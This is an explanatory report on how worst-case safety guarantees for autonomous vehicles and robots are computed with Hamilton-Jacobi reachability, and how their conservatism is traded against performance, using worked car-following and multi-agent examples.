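# Why worst-case safety guarantees in multi-agent systems are conservative, and how they are traded against performance

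## What a worst-case safety guarantee promises and how it is computed

A worst-case safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a vehicle or robot can avoid a specified failure, usually a collision, whatever the people and machines around it do within stated physical limits. Control engineers have worked out such guarantees for aircraft, trucks and cars. The proof treats every other road user as if they were trying to cause a crash. Hardly anyone is, so a machine that plans for this keeps long gaps, waits at junctions and sometimes cannot move at all. Engineers call such a guarantee conservative because it forbids states or actions that would be safe given how others actually behave. Designers can let the machine move faster by assuming less hostile behaviour, but the proof then covers only behaviour that fits the assumption.

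In this report, the ego agent is the vehicle or robot whose actions the engineer controls and whose safety the engineer analyses. The other agent is any person, vehicle or robot that shares the space but is outside the engineer's control.

### One car following another

Two cars drive in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower is the ego agent and the leader is the other agent. The leader can brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower can brake at 6 m/s², and its brakes take effect 0.5 s after the leader's. The failure set, the states that count as a safety failure, contains every state in which the gap between the bumpers is negative. How large must the gap be now to guarantee that the follower stays out of the failure set?

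The worst thing the leader can do is to brake as hard as it can until it stops, because any gentler braking leaves it further down the road at every later moment. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the leader needs 25 m. The follower covers 10 m during the delay and another 33.3 m while braking. The gap has to absorb the difference:

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) − 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m

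This sum is correct if the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, because the gap then keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

The assumed action set contains the actions the analysis allows the other agent to take, in this case any braking up to 8 m/s². A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The safe set contains every state from which the ego agent has a policy that avoids failure, whichever actions in the assumed action set the other agent takes. At 20 m/s, a gap of 18.3 m is on the edge of the safe set. A gap of 15 m is outside it because, if the leader brakes fully, the follower hits the stationary car at 6.3 m/s even if it brakes as early and as hard as it can.

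Now suppose the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s². Both cars then need 33.3 m to stop, so the required gap is only the 10 m the follower travels during its delay. Changing only the assumed braking limit of the leader, which the designer does not control, removes 8.3 m, or 45%, of the original gap. If the leader does brake at 8 m/s², a follower 10 m behind hits it at a closing speed of about 7 m/s.

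Researchers on platooning, where vehicles drive in close formation, use the same reasoning. *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning* (2015) defines a truck platoon as safe if, whatever one vehicle does, all the followers have an input that avoids a collision. *Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (2020) requires a minimum distance to remain after the vehicle in front has braked fully to a stop, and applies a similar test to the stop line at a traffic light. All such numbers are only as reliable as the bound on the leader's braking. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic with Robust Model Predictive Control-based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise* (2016) assumes that the leader never decelerates beyond its claimed maximum, and notes that the assumption fails if the leader itself crashes. If the leader stopped instantly, the follower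 would need its full 43.3 m to stop.

*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) calls its safe set for a leader and a follower "non-conservative" because the leader can start braking at any moment. Here the word means only that the set includes every state that would be safe against the assumed braking. The 18.3 m above is exact in the same sense, but it is 8.3 m too long on a road where no leader brakes harder than 6 m/s².

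### The Isaacs equation

Stopping distances are enough in the two-car case because the worst action is obvious. When a car might swerve, or two vehicles meet at a junction, the engineer has to compute the worst action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set by solving a zero-sum game between the ego agent and the other agent, in which one's gain is the other's loss. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the discrete-time version.

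Write x for the state, u for the ego agent's action, d for the other agent's action, and f(x, u, d) for the state one step later. In the example x holds the gap, the two speeds and any braking command still waiting out the delay. The safety margin g(x) is a function that is negative exactly in the failure set; the gap in metres will do. A designer who wants 2 m left over at the end subtracts 2 from it. The safety value function V then satisfies the Isaacs equation:

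V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

For a given ego action, the inner minimum finds the other agent's allowed action that leads to the worst next state. The maximum picks the ego action whose worst result is least bad. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the current margin, so a collision now still counts even if the agents later separate. V(x) is thus the safety margin the ego agent can guarantee from x onwards.

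The order of the maximum and the minimum matters because it determines which agent chooses first. Suppose two people walking towards each other in a corridor collide if both step towards the same wall, and the other agent wants a collision. The other agent can always cause one if the ego agent has to step first, but the ego agent can always avoid one if it steps second. The Isaacs equation has the ego agent choose first. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that this does not require believing that opponents react instantly, because whatever the ego agent picks, some allowed action will happen to be the worst reply, and a guarantee has to cover that action too. The other agent knows the ego agent's present choice but not the future.

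To solve the equation, start with V₀ = g, put V₀ into the right-hand side to get V₁, put V₁ in to get V₂, and carry on until the values stop changing. After k rounds, Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin the ego agent can secure over the next k steps. For the two cars at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the iteration gives these values:

| Time covered | Margin from a 15 m gap | Margin from a 20 m gap |
|---|---|---|
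| 0 s | 15.00 m | 20.00 m |
| 1 s | 11.75 m | 16.75 m |
| 2 s | 5.75 m | 10.75 m |
| 3 s | −1.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 4 s | −3.33 m | 1.67 m |

A planner that looked only two seconds ahead would accept the 15 m gap. The values settle after 39 steps, when the follower has also stopped, and from then on V equals the gap minus 18.33 m. The starting point of the iteration matters because the equation has more than one solution. Any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it, for example, but marks every state as unsafe. Iterating downwards from g gives the largest solution, and so the largest safe set.

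From any state with V(x) ≥ 0, the policy that always takes the maximising action avoids the failure set at every future step, whatever allowed action the other agent takes. To see why, note that if V(x) ≥ 0, both terms inside the outer minimum are at least 0. The first term then places the present state outside the failure set. The second ensures that, under the maximising action, the next state has a value of at least 0 for every allowed d. The same argument applies to each later state. If V(x) is negative and the other agent can respond to each ego action, the other agent can force a failure within a finite number of steps, so no other policy could enlarge the safe set under the same assumptions.

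In continuous time a partial differential equation takes the place of the iteration:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The solver starts at time 0 and works backwards. The minimum with 0 lets V fall but never rise as the solver covers more time. The comparison with g(x) has the same effect in the stepwise equation.

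In the continuous version, the standard theorems linking V to the safe set can fail where V = 0. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that these theorems lacked a condition. For each state and ego action, the velocities the other agent can produce must form a convex set, one without holes or dents. In their counterexample, the state drifts towards a single forbidden point. The ego agent can add any sideways speed from −1 to 1, while the other agent must add exactly −1 or exactly 1. V is 0 at the start, so the old theorem implied that failure was unavoidable, but the ego agent can always miss the point because the other agent cannot produce the speeds in between. If the condition holds and the failure set includes its own boundary, the safe set is where V is strictly positive. Hirsch and colleagues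 do not think practitioners need to worry about this for now, and a few centimetres of extra margin keep a real vehicle away from V = 0 anyway.

Computing time is the more practical obstacle. The standard solvers store V on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) could work interactively with up to three variables and slowly with four or five. Computers have improved since, but the grid still grows exponentially. Oh and colleagues instead train neural networks to approximate V, including for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The proof above concerns exact solutions, so it does not by itself cover a trained network.

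The method works backwards from failure because this makes worst-case analysis much more realistic about the ego agent. The backward computation takes the ego agent's later reactions into account. If the other car swerves, for example, the ego car can swerve too. It therefore rules out fewer states than a forward computation, which finds every place the other agent could reach and plans a path around all of them. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, point out that the forward computation ignores the ego agent's ability to react later. The region to avoid grows with the time covered until the planner finds no path.

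### From pursuit games to collision avoidance

The mathematics comes from military research. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then serving mainly the US Air Force. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* recounts that he and his colleagues were looking for the best way to steer a missile towards an aircraft, but each scheme they proposed failed against some manoeuvre of the target. Isaacs concluded that they could not answer the question without also asking how the aircraft could best evade the missile. His first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), describes a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more sharply and can survive only by evading it until rescue comes. This became known as the homicidal chauffeur problem.

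In *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Breitner (2003) finds early forms of dynamic programming and backward analysis in that report. The iteration above is based on these two ideas. Hardly anyone outside RAND could have known about them from Isaacs's work, because he published the theory only in internal papers until his book *Differential Games* came out in 1965. A journal rejected the work, and colleagues called it too hard or not rigorous. One of the internal papers, *Differential Games II* (1954), dealt with the definition of a differential game.

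Others then solved particular games in full. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) identifies Antony Merz's doctoral thesis as the definitive work on the homicidal chauffeur, and describes a variant in which both players drive cars with a minimum turning radius. Merz published an analytical solution to the two-car game in 1972, so developers of reachability software still test against it, as *HJ-Gauss* (2026) does.

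A pursuit game can be treated as a safety analysis in which the evader is the ego agent, the pursuer is the other agent, and the capture states are the failure set. Isaacs wanted to know from which states the pursuer can force a capture, and the safe states are all the others. Mitchell and colleagues applied this approach to air traffic. They first solved the game of two identical cars numerically on a grid and compared the boundary of the unsafe set with some 240,000 points from the analytical solution. The average error was below 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. Because the error can have either sign, a computed boundary needs some added margin before it can count as a proof of safety.

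They then took flight data from the control centre responsible for northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, with each aircraft once as the pursuer, and raised an alarm if either had entered the other's unsafe set. In about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms. That is a good result for such a hostile assumption. One reason is that controllers keep aircraft at cruising height five nautical miles apart, whereas cars pass within a metre or two of each other, so most pairs of aircraft never come near the boundary of an unsafe set.

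Later work added tasks and human drivers. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) studies two aircraft that must stay apart in the wind while reaching assigned windows of space and time. Leung and colleagues put a reachability-based controller into a full-scale car and had it swap lanes with a second car that started alongside. The test car avoided a collision even when the other car acted carelessly or tried to hit it.

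### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Few designers let the maximising policy drive, because all it does is maximise the margin. The follower would brake and fall back for as long as that increased its guaranteed gap. Designers instead use V in a safety filter, a runtime mechanism that passes the ego agent's intended action if it is safe and changes it otherwise. The filter is needed because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. The filter therefore tests the next state. Suppose the follower is 21 m behind the leader and its intended action is to hold 20 m/s for another 0.1 s. If the leader starts to brake fully in that instant, the gap will shrink by 20.3 m by the time both cars stop, so V at the next state is 0.7 m and the filter passes the action. From 20 m, the same action leads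 to V = −0.3 m, so the filter has to brake outright or make a milder correction. If it finds no acceptable version of the intended action, it uses a fallback policy, and the maximising policy can always serve as one.

A control barrier function does a similar job, but it also limits how fast the system can approach the edge of the safe set. It is a function h of the state that constrains the controls so that the system never leaves that set. In discrete time, every state with h(x) ≥ 0 must lie outside the failure set, and from every such state some ego action must keep the next value of h at or above a stated fraction of its present value, whatever allowed action the other agent takes. If the fraction is 0.9, a value of 10 may drop to 9 and then to 8.1, but never below zero. Oh and colleagues prove that V itself qualifies, since the maximising action never lets V decrease. In the two-car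 example, holding speed for one more step reduces V by 2 m in the worst case. With a fraction of 0.9, the follower may therefore hold speed only while V is at least 20 m, which means a gap of 38.3 m; with 0.8 the gap is 28.3 m. A plain test of V ≥ 0 lets the follower hold speed until the gap is 20.3 m, so the barrier constraint slows it earlier and more gently. Most barrier functions that engineers construct for uncertain systems without solving the Isaacs equation cover only part of the largest safe set, which makes them more conservative.

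### Why designers want such a guarantee

Many planners for autonomous cars predict what people will do from a probability model. Leung and colleagues use such a planner but argue that it cannot ensure safety alone, because the model does not enforce safety with certainty, may represent dangerous but unlikely events badly, and takes too long to evaluate when a driver suddenly departs from its predictions. They keep the planner for ordinary driving because it performs well while people behave as modelled, and they use V for the remaining cases. They compute V in advance and store it in a table, so the controller only has to look up a value at runtime. The controller runs 100 times a second, whichever planner sits above it.

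The second reason is the most important, because estimating the probability of a rare event takes a lot of data. Suppose leaders brake at 8 m/s² in one out of every 100,000 encounters. A record of 50,000 independent encounters then has a 61% chance of containing no such case, and a model fitted to that record has little basis for estimating how likely such braking is. Worst-case analysis replaces that probability with the hardest braking that tyres and road allow, which an engineer can measure on a test track. The 18.3 m gap is then sufficient whether the leader brakes for a child, by mistake or to cause a crash.

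This also makes the guarantee easier to check, because a reviewer can list what it depends on: the equations of motion, the failure set, the assumed action set, correct measurements of the state, and a start inside the safe set. Oh and colleagues treat the first three as part of the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers expect it to work correctly. Physical limits bound how hard the leader can brake. They also bound how a pedestrian on the pavement can move, but within those limits the pedestrian could turn and run into the road at any moment, and a car that allows for this has to crawl past every pedestrian it meets.

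## Finding which assumptions make the guarantee pessimistic

Two groups of engineers describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in opposite ways, and both are correct because they compare the result with different things. Leung and colleagues chose it for their test car because they consider the set of states it rules out "not overly-conservative". Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, write that the same kind of analysis leads to "extremely conservative" trajectories.

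Leung and colleagues compare the worst-case guarantee with other ways of calculating a defence against the same hostile driver. The exact solution of the Isaacs equation gives the largest safe set possible under its assumptions. Chiu and colleagues instead compare the guarantee with what drivers do, and object that the ego agent has to plan for hostile behaviour that is unlikely to happen.

A guarantee can therefore be too restrictive for two reasons. A crude calculation may rule out states that are safe even against the assumed opponent, and a more accurate calculation recovers those states while keeping the proof valid. If the calculation is already exact, the guarantee is too restrictive because the assumed opponent is more hostile than real road users, and only changing that assumption will help.

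### Forward and backward reachable sets

The forward reachable set contains every state the other agent could be in after a given time. A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a disc of 10 m radius after 5 s. The disc has an area of 314 m², enough to cover a two-lane road and both pavements. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the other agent can force a failure, whatever the ego agent does. The safe set is everything outside it.

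Suppose a car 4.5 m long is driving at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who is 40 m ahead and 4 m to the side of the strip of road the car will cover. The car can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and contact with a stationary car does not count as a failure. A planner that avoids the forward reachable set has to allow for every position the pedestrian could reach in the 4 s before the car arrives. These positions fill a disc of 8 m radius that covers the car's path, so the planner has to slow the car or change its route now.

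The backward calculation lets the car delay the decision to brake until it sees what the pedestrian does. The car needs 13.3 m to stop, so it can drive on until it is about 15 m away and still be able to stop short of any point the pedestrian can reach in the meantime. From 15 m, the whole car is past the pedestrian in 1.95 s, and the pedestrian needs 2 s to reach the car's path. The car therefore never has to slow down, and the guarantee covers every pedestrian movement at up to 2 m/s.

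If the pedestrian stands only 2 m from the path, the car has to slow down. The pedestrian can step into the path in 1 s, but even the car's front bumper needs 1.3 s to pass from the last point at which the car could have stopped. Improving the calculation would not change this result, because it follows from the assumption that the pedestrian might step out at any moment.

### The other agent's aim and abilities

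Each assumption about the other agent corresponds to a particular part of the Isaacs equation or of the procedure that solves it. An engineer can change only that part, solve the equation again, and compare the two safe sets.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Change that tests it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent wants a failure | The minimum over d | Use a maximum, or a model of ordinary behaviour |
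| It may use its full physical ability | The limits on d | Narrow the limits |
| It sees the ego agent's action first | The minimum sits inside the maximum | Swap the two |
| Several agents act as one | A single d holds all their actions | Let only one be hostile at a time |
| Hostility never ends | The iteration runs until the values settle | Allow only a limited number of hostile rounds |
| The ego agent learns nothing | The limits on d never respond to what the ego agent sees | Let them depend on its observations |

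The gains from such tests cannot be added together. For instance, if the leader in the two-car example is trying to avoid a crash, its maximum braking force hardly matters.

Replacing the minimum over d with a maximum treats the other agent as cooperative. The resulting set is not a guarantee, because it relies on the other agent's help, but it gives an upper limit on what could be recovered by assuming that agent is less hostile. At 20 m/s, a leader who wants to prevent a crash keeps driving, and the required gap falls from 18.3 m to zero. Real drivers lie between these extremes, since they do not want to be hit but will brake for their own reasons. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) solves a cooperative problem of this kind for two cars that meet beside a stranded vehicle. In its simulation, the oncoming car swerved towards the kerb to make room, which a hostile driver would not do.

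The limits on d determine how much harm a hostile driver can do. When the leader is assumed to brake at about 8 m/s², changing that figure by 1 m/s² changes the required gap by about 3 m. Changing a limit and recalculating the gap is easy when the limit is a listed number, but the equations of motion can also give a driver abilities that the listed limits don't show. Leung and colleagues gave the human-driven car the same power, steering and friction limits as their test car. To save a state variable, however, they let it change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, the human-driven car could make the test car swerve just by staying in its own lane, slightly off centre.

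### Who chooses first

In the Isaacs equation, the other agent knows the ego agent's present action but not its future ones. *RAnGE* (2024) calls this an "instantaneous information advantage". *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) formally limits this advantage by requiring that if two of the ego agent's plans are identical up to some moment, the other agent's responses must also be identical up to that moment.

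The corridor example, a left-or-right dodge, shows how much the advantage of moving second can be worth. If the margin is +1 for an escape and −1 for a collision, the ego agent always gets −1 when it steps first and +1 when it steps second.

If both agents instead choose at once, and the ego agent steps towards the left wall with probability p, it survives with probability 1 − p when the other agent steps left and with probability p when the other agent steps right. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when p = 1/2, so the ego agent can survive half the time by tossing a coin, whatever the other agent does.

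Surviving half the time is not a guarantee, however, because the other agent can still pick the worst reply by chance. An engineer who wants certainty therefore gains nothing by assuming that both agents choose at once. The engineer gains only by accepting a stated probability of failure, or if the ego agent can actually respond after the other agent has committed.

In many driving problems the order makes no difference anyway. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, give the condition for this, which goes back to Isaacs. For every state x and every direction p, the following must hold, where f is again the rate at which the state changes:

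max over u of min over d of p · f(x, u, d) = min over d of max over u of p · f(x, u, d)

The condition holds whenever u and d enter f in separate terms, because each agent can then choose the best value of its own term without knowing the other's choice. For example, the relative acceleration of two cars in a lane is the leader's acceleration minus the follower's, so neither driver gains by knowing the other's choice of acceleration. The two cars' actions also enter separately in the equations of Leung and colleagues.

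The condition fails when the effect of one agent's choice depends on the other's. Suppose the margin changes at the rate −u × d, where the ego agent's choice u and the other agent's choice d can each be only −1 or 1. As in the dodge example, the order matters, because the rate is −1 if the ego agent chooses first and +1 if it chooses second. Buckdahn and colleagues prove that if both agents may randomise over shorter and shorter time steps, the two orders lead to the same expected result.

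When a computer solves the game in steps, swapping the maximum and the minimum can change the answer even if Isaacs's condition holds. In that case the difference shrinks as the steps get shorter, so halving the step helps to check whether the order matters.

### How long hostility lasts, and what the ego agent learns

The standard analysis assumes that the other agent never gives up. Suppose a pursuer at 22 m/s chases an ego car that flees along a straight road at 20 m/s. The pursuer gains 2 m every second. A lead of 20 m is enough if the chase lasts no more than 10 s, but no lead is enough if the chase has no time limit.

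Leung and colleagues avoided this problem by making the two cars equally capable over the long run, so that the unsafe set stops growing. When the other car is faster or more powerful, they suggest computing the set over a limited time horizon, and the guarantee then holds only for that horizon.

Stopping the iteration early tests the assumption poorly because it ignores every later collision, as the 15 m gap showed. A better test is to assume that the leader is hostile for a while and then holds its speed. The engineer first solves the game for a leader that holds its speed, then starts the hostile rounds from that solution instead of from g. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² for 1 s, the follower needs a gap of 5.3 m. If it brakes for 2 s, the follower needs 13.3 m. After 2.5 s the leader has stopped, so any longer period of hostility gives the original 18.3 m. Most of that gap therefore protects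 against a driver who keeps braking hard for more than a second. Chiu and colleagues build a planner on the same idea, modelling other drivers as hostile at first and cooperative afterwards.

The standard analysis also assumes that the ego agent learns nothing during an encounter. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this assumption alone. In its simulation, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who is either a pedestrian able to move at up to 2 m/s in both directions or a Segway rider able to reach 8 m/s in one. Hu and colleagues computed two policies at the same grid resolution, one that guards against both possibilities throughout and one that accounts for what the car will learn by watching. Neither policy failed in 1,000 randomised trials with people who behaved as modelled, but the mean time to complete the drive was 6.27 s with the first policy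 and 4.73 s with the second.

This comparison changes slightly more than one assumption. To use learning, Hu and colleagues also had to assume that the car's belief keeps up with the person's behaviour, and the faster policy is safe only while that is true.

### Several agents at once

With several other agents, d contains all their actions, and the minimum is the value under the most harmful combination. Chiu and colleagues point out that a zero-sum game has only two sides, so all agents except the ego agent belong to one colluding group.

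How much safety is lost by relaxing this assumption depends on whether the other agents' mistakes are related. Suppose five drivers are nearby, and each independently does something dangerous in one encounter out of 100,000. At least one of them does so in about one encounter out of 20,000, but at least two do so in only about one out of a billion. An engineer who allows for only one hostile driver at a time then gives up very little protection. But drivers who brake for the same child or slide on the same ice are not independent, so several can easily endanger the car at once, as the coalition in the equation does, without coordinating.

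Many engineers go further and analyse the ego agent with each other agent separately, which can make the result too optimistic. Suppose the two-car example also has a lorry 5 m behind the ego car, with its speed limited to 20 m/s. The lorry can brake as hard as the ego car, but it starts braking 0.5 s later. The ego car can avoid the leader, 18.3 m ahead, by braking, and it can avoid the lorry by holding its speed. If the leader now brakes fully, the ego car has to brake at once, and the lorry hits it at a closing speed of 3 m/s even though the lorry's driver brakes as soon and as hard as possible. The ego car starts inside the safe set for each pair, but no action it takes can avoid both collisions.

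Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, found that pairwise avoidance can fail even among vehicles that are all controlled to avoid collisions. They simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and can only turn. For each pair, they computed a safety value function, which gives a policy that lets one vehicle avoid the other whatever the other does but does not account for a third vehicle.

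In the baseline, each vehicle avoided whichever neighbour was most dangerous at that moment. In one run with three vehicles, vehicles 1 and 3 turned away from each other while vehicle 2 turned away from vehicle 1. Neither vehicle 2 nor vehicle 3 was avoiding the other, so they moved closer together. When vehicles 2 and 3 reacted to each other, vehicles 1 and 3 began to converge again. The pattern repeated until the vehicles had entered one another's danger zones.

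Chen and colleagues solved this with an optimisation program that decides which vehicles avoid which others. In each pair, at most one vehicle has to avoid the other, and no vehicle has to avoid more than one other. Three vehicles form three pairs, and the program can cover them all by having vehicle 1 avoid 2, vehicle 2 avoid 3, and vehicle 3 avoid 1. They prove that if each vehicle starts outside the unsafe set for the one it has to avoid, all three stay out of one another's danger zones. In 200 simulations with random starting positions, every group of three succeeded.

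Each vehicle can take on only one pair, but four vehicles form six pairs and eight form 28, so some pairs are left uncovered. The program still did much better than the baseline in groups of four to eight, though without a proof of safety. It also depends on every vehicle following its instructions, so it cannot replace worst-case analysis for people the designer does not control.

Bansal and Tomlin describe the same gap in terms of sets. The union of the unsafe sets for each pair of vehicles leaves out states in which avoiding one vehicle means hitting another. Finding those states requires solving the game for all the vehicles together.

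### Errors from the computation

Engineers use pairs largely because a grid for the full game would have too many points to compute. Leung and colleagues needed seven state variables for only two cars. They used 13 grid points for each of two variables and nine for each of the other five, or about 10 million points. Even with neighbouring points 2.5 m apart in the direction the test car faced and 0.8 m apart sideways, the computation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. Halving the spacing for all seven variables would multiply the number of points by 128 and raise the computing time to more than a year. A third car would add four variables (two coordinates, a heading and a speed), which at nine points each would multiply the original number of points by 6,561.

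The calculation can therefore introduce errors unrelated to the other agent's intentions. Some methods make the result too cautious. Bansal and Tomlin note, for example, that methods that approximate nonlinear dynamics as linear can mark far too many states as unsafe. A coarse grid or a trained neural network can make the result either too cautious or not cautious enough.

Bansal and Tomlin trained a network in 20 hours on a three-vehicle problem with nine state variables, but without a guarantee. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) restores a guarantee by shrinking the learned safe set, which removed 26% of it in a three-car problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) reaches 13 state variables by training on the results of a tree search, and calls the learned functions candidate barrier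 functions.

To separate the two kinds of error, the engineer can keep every assumption fixed and refine the calculation. Any change in the safe set then comes from the calculation, but if the set hardly changes and is still too small, the assumptions are making it small. A grid that already takes 70 hours to compute is hard to refine for the full problem, so the engineer can run the test on a version with fewer variables.

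Leung and colleagues had to separate the effects of several errors. In their experiments the safety value fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, although in theory their controller should have kept it from going below zero. They attribute this mainly to the model of their own car, which let the steering change instantly to any angle, whereas the real steering takes about 2 s to move from one limit to the other. They suspect that the coarse grid also contributed.

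A larger safety buffer would not have solved the problem. The value was only about 0.5 when the cars started side by side, so a buffer large enough to give the steering time to respond would have prevented the lane swap even with a careful human driver. The table of values was too pessimistic about the other car and too optimistic about the test car's steering. Relaxing the assumptions about the human driver before correcting the steering model would have removed some of the caution that partly compensated for the model's error.

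## Measuring what the pessimism costs and when it matters

Once the engineer has corrected the model of the ego agent and refined the grid, any remaining caution comes from the assumptions about other people. Before relaxing one of these assumptions, the engineer should find out how much it reduces performance, because sometimes the reduction is almost zero. Hardly anyone would weaken the proof behind Mitchell and colleagues' aircraft alarm to get rid of its three false warnings. But the same kind of assumption can make a robot in a lunchtime crowd fail at its whole task.

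### What to measure

The quickest measure of the pessimism is the size of the safe set, the share of grid points at which V is not negative. The engineer can compute it before building anything. But it counts all states equally, including states that no car ever visits, so it helps to convert the edge of the set into something road users would notice, such as lane capacity. If every car in a lane drives at 20 m/s and keeps the 18.3 m gap from the two-car example, each 4.5 m car takes up 22.8 m of road, and the lane carries about 3,150 cars an hour. With the 10 m gap, it carries about 4,970. Assuming that leaders may brake at 8 m/s² rather than 6 m/s² therefore reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third.

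When a system uses a safety filter, a more direct measure is the share of actions the filter changes. The engineer logs the intended and executed actions at every step and counts how often they differ. The size of each change also matters, since braking slightly in one step out of ten may reduce performance less than one full stop per trip. To estimate how many changes were unnecessary, the engineer can replay each encounter with the intended action and check whether a failure follows. The replay is only approximate because the other agent might have reacted differently.

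Task completion is the share of runs in which the ego agent reaches its goal within a time limit, and completion time is how long it takes. They should be reported together because the mean completion time over finished runs leaves out the failures. If the agent finishes 90 of 100 runs in 20 s each but not the other ten, that mean is 20 s. Counting each unfinished run as 120 s, the time limit, raises the mean to 30 s.

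The ego agent can also save time in ways that leave others worse off. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse, two at a time, build towers of blocks while a robot drove back and forth through the same small workspace. They measured how many goals per second the robot and the people each reached, and found that more efficient robot navigation often made the people slower and less comfortable.

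The failure rate is the hardest of these measures to estimate. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, neither policy failed in 1,000 trials. But a policy with a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would still complete 1,000 trials without failing about 5% of the time. Their trials therefore cannot rule out that one policy fails two or three times in 1,000 and the other almost never.

### Failure rate against completion time

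Nearly every filter has a setting that makes it more or less cautious, such as the size of its buffer. To compare two filters, the engineer runs each at several settings and plots completion time against failure rate, which gives a curve for each filter. The better filter at a given failure rate is the one with the shorter completion time.

Comparing two safety filters at only one setting each can give the wrong answer, because the difference may mostly reflect how cautious their designers were. Suppose filter A takes 8 s per crossing and fails in 1 run out of 1,000, while filter B takes 6 s and fails in 4. If A takes 5.5 s once its buffer is reduced enough that it also fails in 4 runs out of 1,000, A is the better filter at that failure rate.

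The engineer can also reach any point on the straight line between two settings by picking one of them at random before each run. Tossing a fair coin between A's two settings gives a mean time of 6.75 s and 2.5 failures per 1,000 runs. A new filter that takes 7 s and fails 3 times per 1,000 runs is therefore worse on both measures than this mix.

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, made such a plot for a robot that balances on a ball and crosses a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. They ran only 10 or 20 trials per method in each condition, too few to count rare collisions, so they plotted the smallest distance between the robot and a person. Some participants walked naturally, some walked straight ahead without regard for collisions, and some turned back suddenly. When people walked naturally, a neural network's predictions were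 off by 0.26 m on average, compared with 0.39 m when the robot assumed that everyone would keep their current velocity. Yet the two methods were indistinguishable in both safety and time, so more accurate prediction did not by itself improve performance, although so few trials could have missed a small gain.

### A car between two others

When more cars are nearby, worst-case analysis can leave no safe state at all. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed an ego car driving in a lane between two cars with human drivers. Each human driver could accelerate or brake at up to 1.5 m/s², and the ego car at up to 2 m/s². With only the car in front, they found a safe set. When they added the car behind and assumed both drivers were hostile, the safe set was empty.

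The reason is that the ego car has no influence on the total room between the other two. Write a₁ for the acceleration of the leader, u for that of the ego car and a₃ for that of the car behind. The front gap changes with acceleration a₁ − u and the rear gap with acceleration u − a₃. Adding the two gaps gives the total room r, and u cancels out:

r″ = (a₁ − u) + (u − a₃) = a₁ − a₃

In the worst case, the leader brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the car behind accelerates at 1.5 m/s², so r″ = −3 m/s². If the outer cars start at equal speeds with 60 m of room between them, r = 60 − 1.5t², which reaches zero after 6.3 s. By then the ego car has hit one of them. More room only delays the collision, and even 600 m closes in 20 s. An ego car that starts in the middle at the same speed can avoid both cars for the full 6.3 s, so a guarantee over 5 s would still have safe states, but a guarantee without a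 time limit has none, however powerful the ego car's brakes and engine are.

Assuming that only one driver is hostile does not solve the problem. If the leader brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the car behind holds its speed, a 60 m gap between them still closes in 8.9 s, so the ego car needs the driver behind to react.

Bahati and colleagues therefore modelled that driver with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic engineers use for cars following one another:

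acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = vT + vc/(2√(ab))

Here v is the rear car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach, s the gap, c the closing speed, and a and b the strongest acceleration and braking. T is a reaction time, and s\* is the gap the driver wants, which has a minimum of zero. In the new game, the hostile rear driver can choose only T, and the formula then determines its acceleration, which it could previously choose directly.
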